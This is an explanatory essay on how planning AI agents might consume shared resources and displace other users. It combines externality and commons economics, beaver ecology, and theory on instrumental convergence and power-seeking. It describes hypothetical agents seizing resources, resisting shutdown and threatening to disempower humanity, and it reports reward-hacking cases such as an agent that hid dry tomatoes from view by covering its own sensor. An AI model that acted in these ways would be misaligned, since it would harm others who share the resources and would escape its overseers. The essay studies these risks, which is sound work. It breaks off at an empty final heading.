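# How Planning AI Agents Could Reshape Shared Environments and Displace Other Users

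## What does it mean for an AI agent to alter an environment that others depend on?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer system that acts to achieve a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents follow a fixed routine. Others plan by predicting the likely results of each course of action and choosing the one that best serves their goal. That course often involves changing something outside the agent, such as a booking calendar, a power supply or shared software, and other people usually rely on the same things. Those people can lose out even if the agent is neither malicious nor faulty. Economists, ecologists and AI researchers have each studied parts of this problem, using different terms.

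*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions of an agent from computer science, four of which place the agent in an environment that it perceives and acts on. One of the four, from Franklin and Graesser (1997), adds that the agent acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future". The agent therefore changes the environment it will have to work with next. None of the four definitions mentions anyone else, though in practice other people usually use the same environment.

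### Agents that plan

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets stricter criteria for the agents he considers. He asks which AI systems might one day take power from people, and focuses on those with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to work out which actions lead to which outcomes, then choose actions whose outcomes score well against their objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models cover the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the surrounding environment. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

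His everyday example of planning is a trip to New York. The traveller books a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. Getting up early makes sense only because of the flight.

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, along with, as far as he could tell, various self-driving cars. He doesn't count a thermostat or a forest fire, though a fire brings about a certain kind of result quite reliably. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game board. A system can count as a planner however it works internally, as long as treating it as one predicts what it does, and it may have no goal until someone gives it a task. Carlsmith thought in 2021 that the systems of the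 day lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, but those models are now several generations old.

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses actions by working out their consequences over many steps towards an objective. In shared environments, the ability to plan matters most, since even an agent of modest ability can fill up a booking system. Greater capability lets an agent change more of the environment, while greater strategic awareness lets it anticipate how other users will react.

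### Shared resources and costs that nobody pays

An agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions can change and that its success depends on. A café owner's environment includes the street, the water main, the card-payment system, the regulars and the council's rules. A shared resource is any part of the environment that others also use, such as the kerb where delivery vans stop for the café and its neighbours.

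The café roasts its own beans, and the roasting fills the stairwell with smoke. The smoke is a side effect, a change that the owner causes but that is not part of her objective. It is also an externality, because it harms the tenant upstairs, who had no say in it and receives no payment. But a side effect may harm nobody, and an externality may be deliberate, as when the owner sets out tables across the pavement and pedestrians have to step into the road. Externalities can also be benefits. The café's lit windows make the street safer at night, for example, and nobody pays the owner for that.

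Some losses happen only through market prices. If the café does well and hires more staff, wages for kitchen work rise, and the bakery two doors down pays more for the same help. Economists call this a price effect, or pecuniary externality. The baker's loss is real, but it goes to his staff as higher wages, whereas the harm from smoke benefits no one. For that reason economists usually treat price effects as a matter of who gets what, and ordinary externalities as a source of waste. The distinction is useful, but it does little for someone who has been priced out, and a very large buyer can price out many people.

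Suppose the owner now moves into the flat upstairs. The smoke is in her own bedroom, so she buys a filter. She has internalised the cost, meaning she chooses as if some or all of it were her own. Kindness or a fine could have had the same result.

Displacement is the most serious of these outcomes. It happens when others lose the use of a resource, place or role because someone took it, changed it or outbid them, as when the café adds a second room by taking over the lease of the cobbler next door. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, a philosophical paper on how new tools upset settled ways of living, gives the larger example of Amazon, which began as a small and unremarkable online bookshop. As it grew, the book trade changed until it suited Amazon's way of doing business better than that of traditional shops, and established bookshops went under without Amazon having to seize anything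 from them. The paper argues that such disruptions put everyone affected under pressure to adapt, and that adapting takes money and skill, which people have in very unequal amounts. On that account, who gets hurt depends on people's ability to adapt as well as on the size of the change.

### The beaver's pond

Biologists studied this subject long before computer scientists did. Darwin wrote a book on what earthworms do to soil. In *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers*, Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1994) noted that ecology textbooks covered competition, predation, parasitism and mutualism but had no word for the creation and maintenance of habitats. They introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" for an organism that alters the supply of resources to other species by physically changing living or non-living material. An organism does not qualify just by being food for others. Their main example is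 the beaver, which turns living trees into a dam. The dam creates a pond, which changes where the water, sediment and nutrients used by other species go.

*Beaver*, a research review by Brazier, Puttock and colleagues (2020), explains that beavers feel safe from predators in deep, slow water, so they dam streams that are too shallow for them, normally those less than about 0.7 metres deep. Their purpose is fairly narrow, but the dams also affect other species. Amphibians gain places to breed, wetland plants gain light and wet ground, and insects of still water move in. Species that need running water may lose habitat, although some studies found them still abundant on the undammed stretches.

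The effect of beaver dams on fish depends on the stream. Two studies of upland streams found no sign that dams stopped fish from moving. In two lowland streams in Lithuania, researchers saw no salmonids (the family of salmon and trout) and no salmonid spawning sites above the dam complexes. The mix of fish was more even above the dams than below, because the fish that usually dominated could not get in. Beavers can also harm people, since their burrows sometimes bring down earthen flood banks.

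Sceptics objected that the concept of ecosystem engineering is empty because every organism alters its surroundings somehow. Wright and Jones (2006), in *The Concept of Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers Ten Years On*, replied that every organism also eats, and ecologists developed the theory of food webs from that fact. They advise working out how the engineer alters the physical surroundings, then how each of the other species responds. This approach also suits AI agents, since a single change to a web service may help one user and lock out another.

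Jones and colleagues argue that the largest effects come from ecosystem engineers that have a big impact individually, live densely over wide areas for a long time, and leave lasting structures that control many flows at once. This point about scale also applies to software, which runs in many copies, and a good deal of it becomes infrastructure.

The theory of niche construction, which the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee named and developed with colleagues, includes the effects of environmental change on the organism that caused it. In niche construction, organisms modify their own and each other's niches, and with them the pressures of natural selection. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) point out in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that a dam alters selection on beavers themselves, in traits ranging from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. This effect continues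 as long as the dam and lake last, which can be longer than the builders live. Biologists call this legacy an ecological inheritance. The effects on the beavers can be unwelcome, since sediment settles in the still water and a pond may eventually fill up and turn into meadow. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, describes the general pattern, in which a lineage that keeps transforming the resources it lives on meets the same problem again in a stronger form.

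Laland and colleagues note that nobody disputes that niche construction occurs, only how far evolutionary theory has to change to accommodate it. Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, a review of the book by Odling-Smee and colleagues, remarked on how bold it was to rank niche construction second only to natural selection in evolution. The comparison with AI agents needs only the undisputed point that a changed environment affects both whoever changed it and their neighbours.

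The comparison with beavers is weaker on timescale, because fish have had millennia to adjust to beavers, while those who share an environment with a newly deployed software agent have had no such chance. An introduced species may be a closer match. The review *The impacts of biological invasions* reports that newly arrived ecosystem engineers can create or destroy habitats for other species, and that their effects are often stronger where conditions are already harsh.

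The comparison with beavers fails mainly because planning agents have foresight. One early critic complained that the word "engineer" implies intent, and Wright and Jones could answer that the definition never mentioned intent. An account of beavers can leave intent out, but it is the most important part of an account of planning agents. Before building a dam, a planner can predict what it will do to the trout, compare a lower dam, another site or a side channel for the fish, and then choose. Any harm that it foresees and still causes is therefore part of an option that it preferred to the others. Foresight makes harm easier to avoid, but it also allows a planner to put the harm where it will meet the least resistance, or to finish before the neighbours notice. An agent that accurately predicts somebody's loss has no reason to prevent it unless the loss matters to its objective.

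### How much weight the losses of others get

An example with invented numbers shows how much that last point matters. Suppose a planning agent runs a farm on a stream and can dam it, and let m be the amount of change. The extra water is worth 12m to the farm. Later, silt builds up and banks need repair, and the farm loses m², which rises faster than the dam does. People downstream lose water they were using, a loss of 2m².

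An agent that ignores the people downstream maximizes 12m − m², the farm's benefit minus its later cost. Each further unit of m adds 12 to the benefit and roughly 2m to the later cost, so the agent continues until 2m equals 12, at m = 6. The farm gains 72 − 36 = 36, but the people downstream lose 72, so their combined loss is 36 compared with having no dam.

If the agent counts the others' losses in full, it maximizes the total, 12m − 3m², by choosing m = 2. The farm then gains 20 and the others lose 8, for a net gain of 12.

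An agent between these extremes gives the losses of others a weight k, from 0 (it ignores them) to 1 (it counts them in full). It chooses m to maximize 12m − m² − 2km². A further unit of m adds 12 and subtracts 2m + 4km, and setting these equal gives m = 6/(1 + 2k).

| Weight on others' losses (k) | Change chosen (m) | Farm's gain | Others' loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 72 | −36 |
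| 0.25 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27 | 18 | +9 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | +12 |

The agent with k = 0 stops at 6 because it foresees the silt. Without that later loss, it would build as high as it could. Depending on the stream therefore restrains the agent, but only to the extent that the agent itself would lose. When many users of one resource all reason this way, economists call the result a commons problem.

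Even a small weight on other people's losses makes a large difference. Raising the weight from 0 to a quarter eliminates the net loss, while raising it from a half to 1 adds only 3. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen, but gains typically shrink near full weight in problems where costs rise smoothly. An agent that gives other people's losses less than full weight may therefore achieve most of the benefit of one that weighs them fully, provided it knows what those losses are.

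Even at k = 1, though, the people downstream are 8 worse off and have not been compensated, because the calculation only counts their loss. The farm could give them 8 of its 20 and still be 12 ahead, but the calculation doesn't require it to. The total is also plus 12 whether the loss of 8 is spread over a hundred households or comes from one family's well running dry. And if the pond helped the neighbours, as a beaver's pond helps frogs, an agent that ignored them would build too little rather than too much.

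The value of k could come from the objective a designer gives the agent, from a law that charges the farm for the damage, or from the neighbours themselves. If the neighbours can refuse, the agent has to pay them at least 2m² for their agreement. Its own calculation then becomes 12m − 3m², and it stops at m = 2 even if it does not care about them. If they cannot refuse, perhaps because they never learn what lowered the stream or cannot stop the agent when they do, k is only as high as designers or the law have made it.

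## Why would a capable planner reshape resources that other people use?

Even an agent that gives no weight to its neighbours' losses needs a reason to use their water or electricity, and few goals are about either. The usual explanation is that resources help with almost any goal, so an agent with an ordinary aim will also want them as a means. AI researchers and philosophers have argued about this since 2008, at first with informal arguments and later with theorems that support a narrower claim.

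### Useful for almost anything

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, try to keep running, keep their current goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

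Bostrom's stock example is a system instructed to make paperclips. Its instructions don't mention people or power stations, but it can make more paperclips if it has more metal and electricity, and it can't make any if someone switches it off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare predicting an advanced planner's behavior to playing chess against a far stronger program. A weak player can't guess the program's next move but can be fairly sure it will win. Similarly, people may not foresee which plan an advanced planner will choose but can still expect it to collect resources, because so many plans need them.

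Others expected such agents to behave better. Hall (2007) and Waser (2008) held that trade and cooperation also help with most goals, so intelligent systems would come to act ethically. Tipler (2015) thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Verbal arguments can't easily settle this disagreement, because so much depends on what the agent could gain and what it would have to give up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore built a mathematical model.

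### A universe in regions

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there, and those actions may consume, return or produce resources. Machines and techniques also count as resources because having them makes further actions possible.

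The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every state of the universe a score. This one is additive, which means the agent scores each region separately and adds up the results:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the state of region 1, U₁ is the agent's score for it, and so on. The agent scores only the final state. It picks a strategy with the highest total score among those it could carry out.

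An agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region stays the same whatever happens there. Anything it does in such a region is purely a means to something elsewhere, even if people live there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in one region that returns the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns it. A "free lunch" needs no starting resources. They then prove three theorems.

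Theorem 1 covers an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a "cheap lunch". If the agent can take that lunch using only resources that one of its best strategies leaves unused, then at least one best strategy extracts resources from the region. The result is weak because, although the agent loses nothing by extracting those resources, a strategy that leaves the region alone may score just as well.

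Theorem 2 is stronger. If the resources from the region would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy extracts something from the region.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares what happens to the region. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the region could contribute. If the agent can gain more than Δ by using the region's resources elsewhere, every best strategy still extracts resources from the region. Even if the agent wrecks the region entirely by its own standards, it loses at most Δ, so any strategy that takes nothing must score lower.

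The mathematics isn't difficult, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful because they show that an optimist who expects an agent to leave an inhabited region alone has to argue either that taking the region's resources would use up more than it yields, or that the agent gives the region enough weight. Tipler's appeal to abundance isn't enough, because an agent with plenty of energy in space can collect that and also take whatever is easy to take here, as long as more still raises its score.

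### Burning bits

A toy version of the model shows that "enough weight" is hard to define. In what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by a weight for that region.

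In a small example under these rules, the human region holds 1, 0, 1, 1, and another region holds five 0s. The agent starts with no energy and scores one point for each of those five 0s it turns into a 1.

If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own five bits to flip two others. The fifth stays a 0 because nothing left is worth burning to flip it, so the agent scores 2. If it is indifferent to the human region, it can burn all four bits there, flip four of its own and score 4. It could also score 4 by burning three human bits and one of its own, so it might spare one human bit by accident.

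Now let each 1 in the human region be worth w to the agent.

| Value of each human 1 (w) | Human region at the end | 1s in the other region | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | A single 1, the rest burnt | 4 | 4 + w |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1, X, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Above 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 + 4w |
| Any value, if the agent has to leave the region alone | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 + 3w |

When w is below ½, the agent burns the human 0 and two of the three human 1s. If it spared those two 1s, it would lose one point elsewhere, because it would have to burn another of its own bits and would have one fewer to flip. The two 1s are worth 2w, so it spares them only if 2w is more than 1. When w is between ½ and 1, it burns only the 0, which is worth nothing to it as it stands. When w is above 1, it uses energy to turn that 0 into a 1 instead of improving its own region, so the human region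 ends up all 1s.

The agent changes the region at every value of w, because leaving it alone always scores one point less than burning the 0. If the inhabitants liked the region as it was, with the 0 in place, they lose most of what they have when w is low, and even when w is high they get a change they never asked for.

In the example of the farm and the stream, the weight k multiplied the losses that people downstream actually suffered, so raising it always brought the agent closer to what they would have wanted. The weight w instead multiplies the agent's own measure of how the region is doing, so if that measure is wrong, raising w makes the agent interfere more. Designers who want an agent to respect its neighbours therefore have to get it to track what those neighbours would lose, which is harder than telling it that their region matters.

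A weight of a quarter was enough to wipe out the net loss on the stream, but in the Bit Universe it saves only one bit out of four, because the costs grow differently. On the stream, each addition to the dam hurt the neighbours more than the last, so even slight concern for them made the agent stop early. In the Bit Universe, every human bit yields the same energy and has the same value to the agent if it is a 1, so the agent has no reason to stop partway, and its behaviour jumps when w crosses a threshold. Real resources include both kinds. The last tenth of a river's flow usually matters far more to the people who use it than the first tenth, whereas idle processors are largely interchangeable.

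### Where the model is too simple

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several limits of the model themselves. Relaxing its assumptions doesn't always help the people in the human region.

Regions in the model affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, but real surroundings also affect each other directly. The tenant above the café lost clean air even though the owner took nothing from her. By omitting such side effects, the model leaves out a common way of harming people. It also leaves out a source of restraint, since damage can spread back to the agent, as the silt did to the farm.

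The agent also finds the best available strategy, which in practice would require near-omniscience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems may have little bearing on which strategies any particular limited system will find. They claim only that a powerful enough approximation of this agent would very likely strip the same region of resources if it could work out how.

Even a perfect planner gains from taking resources only if it has a use for them. If the five bits in the other region had all been 1s at the start, the indifferent agent would have gained nothing by burning the human bits. Many tasks likewise need only limited resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery. In the Bit Universe, delay doesn't matter, because only the final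 state counts and there is no deadline.

A related proposal is to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough, an idea Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to Herbert Simon in 1956. They doubt that this is safe by itself, because one good-enough plan is to build a powerful second agent that does maximise.

The model also assumes that the agent knows what each action will do and that thinking takes no time or effort. Gallow objects that a longer list of options takes more deliberation, and that useful things take time or other resources to get. Being a billionaire would probably help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. To predict what an agent will pursue, one needs to know what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do, as well as the benefits.

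The people in the model's human region never object, bargain, hide anything or fight back. The model includes them only as part of how the region responds to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares still use it to answer Hall and Waser. They argue that an agent will trade with people when trade is the easiest way to get what people have, but that this can be assumed only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent that can get far more by taking will do that instead. On this account, Hall and Waser are right about weak agents but not about very strong ones, because the outcome depends on the agent's power to take rather than on its intelligence.

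### Counting goals

The agent in the Bit Universe has one particular kind of goal. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, so a proof would have to deal with most goals at once. *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (Turner et al., 2021) does this with a counting argument.

They work with Markov decision processes, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward a system for what it does. The agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state pays a reward, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. They define the power of a state s as

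Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest discounted total reward that the agent could collect starting from s. R(s), the reward for s itself, is subtracted because power concerns what the agent can do next. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the two main results. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it in another, then the state with more options has at least as much power on most reward functions, and moves that keep more options open tend to be optimal. "Most" is judged by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each move.

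A small example shows how the count works. An agent can shut itself down permanently, or it can enter a room and settle in corner A or corner B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six assignments, so the agent shuts itself down in those two and enters the room in the other four.

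These theorems are about keeping options open, with shutdown as the extreme way of losing them. Turner and colleagues address resources only by conjecturing, without proof, that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate them "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

Thorstad has two good objections to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. Perhaps most agents would, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

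He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. If shutdown has the reward of 3, the agent shuts down, however many other arrangements would have sent it into the room. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those other arrangements, and the model doesn't include training. In a 2022 follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards in training would instil different goals, most of which would lead to power-seeking, but they label this as speculation.

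Gallow approaches the question through decision theory. He argues that if intelligence is compatible with any goal, we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that the agent is not expected to favour any one possible world over another, that it is as likely to rate a world above the average as below it by the same amount, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. Under those assumptions, in any one-off choice between two actions, such as draining a reservoir or leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

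With more than two options, some biases appear. Actions that leave less to chance are somewhat more likely to come out best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of coming out best. He also finds biases towards actions that allow more choices later and towards preserving one's current desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

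Gallow's result counts against the idea that rationality alone leads agents to seize resources. It has less bearing on agents given specific tasks, because real goals violate his assumption that an agent's preference for one possible world is unrelated to its preference for another. An agent told to cut a factory's costs will rate most low-cost months similarly, so a single resource can help bring about many outcomes that the agent would welcome. People also choose agents' goals rather than assigning them at random, and they mostly ask for things like more sales, faster answers or quicker construction, which tend to be easier to achieve with more electricity, data or computing time.

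### Which kinds of power agents would choose

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad and defends part of the original claim. Tarsney also considers an agent with random goals, but doesn't need Gallow's independence assumption. He assumes that the randomness favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and produces an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. The agent maximises expected utility, the average score of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

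Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He compares four possible meanings of "wider".

| One position gives more power than another if it… | How often a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| offers all the other's prospects and some more | More often than not |
| extends the other's prospects in every direction | With probability 1 |
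| offers a relabelled copy of the other's prospects and some more | At least as often as not |
| extends a relabelled copy of the other's prospects in every direction | More often than not |

The definition in the second row matters most for shared resources. Money, energy and computing power plausibly improve an agent's chances at whatever it is trying to do, so getting more of them comes close to extending its prospects in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". But if it holds even roughly, almost any agent would choose the extra resources and would give something up or take some risk to get them. That also partly answers Gallow's complaint that, on an easy definition of power, its usefulness is no more interesting than the usefulness of free birthday candles.

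Tarsney also says that this may predict little. Nearly every real choice closes off something, so his stricter definitions seldom rank the options an agent actually has, and no definition could rank all of them.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that accepts all but one outcome should choose the first position, because it can rule that outcome out instead of leaving it a 1/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal.

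The prediction is most reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may be relatively uninformative in a crowded world, where even the strongest agents can't expect that much power and seeking power is risky.

He also notes that one person's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But using a shared resource often leaves less for others, as when two farms need the same bucket of water.

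### How much is enough to do harm?

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) distinguishes three claims that discussions of convergence tend to conflate. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would actually pursue those things. The third and strongest, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, is that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

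One critic finds little new in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper. He argues that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans without concern for the beans. An agent that cares somewhat will face trade-offs of a kind that moral philosophers have discussed for decades. He suggests that designers could borrow the philosophers' remedies, such as capping the agent's utility or firmly prohibiting certain acts. They could also have the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic, and score the act lower when that is doubtful. In the Bit Universe, the paper's toy model, they could give the human region a large weight so that the agent would move resources into it.

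Thorstad also thinks the theorems rely on a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

The suggestion about a large weight is the weakest of these. When w is above 1, resources flow into the human region, and the agent uses them to overwrite the 0. Thorstad replies that a flow of resources towards people is not obviously bad. Often it wouldn't be, but a region can gain resources and still lose what its inhabitants cared about.

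As for the wise fool, an agent may understand why people object and still have no motive to act on their objections, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for such an agent, but he objects that the theorems assume one. He is right about what has been proved. As a practical matter, though, Tarsney reasonably replies that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

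Most of this argument concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but an agent could deprive people of a river or a web service just by pursuing a resource to some extent and neglecting what others lose. Thorstad doesn't deny that agents will pursue resources to some extent. Some of the remedies he suggests are aimed at catastrophe, so they would do little about smaller harms. For example, an agent that avoids every act people would call catastrophic could still adopt a plan that dries up a few wells.

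### Agents built on language models

These theorems concern agents that maximise a fixed function, so they don't apply directly to agents built on language models, which do not come with one. In Tarsney's description, a user of such an agent states an objective in ordinary words, the model works out a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and adjusts it in response to what happens. Trainers use rewards to shape these models, but Thorstad points out that the system may come to optimise a different function internally, or none.

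Thorstad thinks the difference is good news. The standard worry is that people will reward the wrong thing, or that a system will learn the wrong lesson from its training. Both have happened. Trainers rewarded one agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to harvest trees in a place full of them, then chopped as fast as it could in new environments and deforested them.

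Those were simple systems, and Thorstad expects language models to do better because they have absorbed so much of what people know and value. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives and relieve suffering.

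This is some evidence that a language model can fill in its user's unstated limits. But it is a single conversation, and the question explicitly described an extreme harm. When an agent displaces other users, the harm is usually a by-product of a sensible step, it falls on people outside the conversation, and nobody asks the agent about it. A model that gives the right answer about tumours may still lock a database halfway through a long task without checking who else is using it.

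In the terms of the farm example, a language-model agent probably has some weight k above 0 from its training and instructions. We have no reason to expect that weight to stay the same across tasks. It may be high when the loss is obvious and close to 0 when the loss is hidden. Further training may also lower it. If trainers reward an agent for finishing tasks and don't penalise it for delaying others, its behaviour could drift towards that of the maximiser in the model, at least within the task, though none of the theorems shows that it must.

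An agent can cause this harm without being a strict maximiser, and Carlsmith's test for a planner doesn't require it to be one either. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a data job by morning on a cluster of computers that several teams share. It would be enough for the agent to take every free processor if more processors help its plan, it has permission to request them, and it has no information about the colleagues whose jobs will have to wait.

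## Does depending on an environment make an agent look after it?

An agent that takes every free processor on a shared cluster tonight may need the cluster again next week. If its job wears out the disks or leads administrators to limit its access, its later work will be harder to complete, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will hold back. But however far ahead it plans, it doesn't count the evening of work its colleagues lose, just as the farm doesn't count the water lost downstream.

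So foresight can make an agent take into account harm that will later affect it, but not harm that affects only other people. Even the prospect of harm to itself restrains the agent less than one might expect, as economists found when they studied sole owners of a resource.

### The patient owner and the impatient one

Suppose an agent owns a stock of fish. It could catch and sell them all today for 100, or catch only the yearly growth and earn 5 a year indefinitely. The choice depends on the agent's discount rate, the percentage by which a payoff loses value for each year of waiting. A permanent income is worth the yearly amount divided by that rate. At 3 per cent, 5 a year is worth about 167 today, so the agent keeps the fish. At 10 per cent, it is worth 50, so the agent does better to sell all the fish and invest the 100 in something that pays 10 a year.

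In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon attributed overfishing to the lack of an owner. Where anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until nobody makes a profit. But in 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a single owner who wants the most profit may hunt a slow-growing species to extinction. His example was the Antarctic blue whale.

In the standard growth model, a population of size S, in waters that can support at most K, grows each year by rS(1 − S/K), where r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. If the price is steady and fishing costs nothing, the most profitable stock to keep is

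S* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

where δ is the discount rate. With r at 5 per cent, an owner who discounts at 3 per cent keeps a fifth of K, and one who discounts at 5 per cent or more keeps nothing. An owner who doesn't discount at all still keeps only half of K, because the population adds the most fish each year at that level. A seal colony that fed on the other half loses it to a perfectly patient owner.

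Real fishing does cost money, and this usually protects the last few fish because they are hard to find. That protection weakens as the owner gets better at finding them, as a capable planner might well do.

The discount factor γ in the power-seeking theorems works like a discount rate. A rate of 3 per cent a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.97, and 10 per cent to about 0.91. A deadline can have a similar effect without anyone choosing a rate, because an agent whose task ends on Friday has no use for the lake after that.

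### Five boats on one lake

Now suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave in the water doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so they can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely from a full lake. If one of them takes 15 tons one month while the others take 10, the remaining 45 tons grow to only 90. For the lake to recover, the five can catch only 40 tons the next month, or 8 each.

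The group has lost 10 tons of fish because one fisher took an extra 5. A sole owner would refuse that trade at any ordinary discount rate. But the fisher bears only 2 tons of the loss and ends up 3 tons ahead, while the other four lose 8 tons between them. He may have predicted all of this exactly. If all five reason the same way, they take 75 tons, and a month later the lake is down to 50 tons.

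The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this commons problem famous in 1968 with a story about herdsmen on an open pasture. Software agents can face the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that spend from one shared credit for a web service, and energy-trading agents that draw on the same reservoir or transmission line. An agent instructed to hold back soon loses out to agents without that instruction.

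Hardin's outcome is common but not inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of users who had kept shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems going for generations, and of others who had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the high pasture as he could feed through the winter. An official fined offenders and kept half the fine.

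The successful groups generally knew who was entitled to use the resource, had a say in the rules, watched one another, and began with small penalties. Fines and a bad reputation make an offender bear part of the loss he causes his neighbours. Even a selfish herdsman therefore has a reason to keep the rules if others can see what he takes and punish him, and if he will still be there next summer. Human users may be unable to monitor or punish a fast software agent that somebody started this morning, and it may be gone by next summer.

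### Language models go fishing

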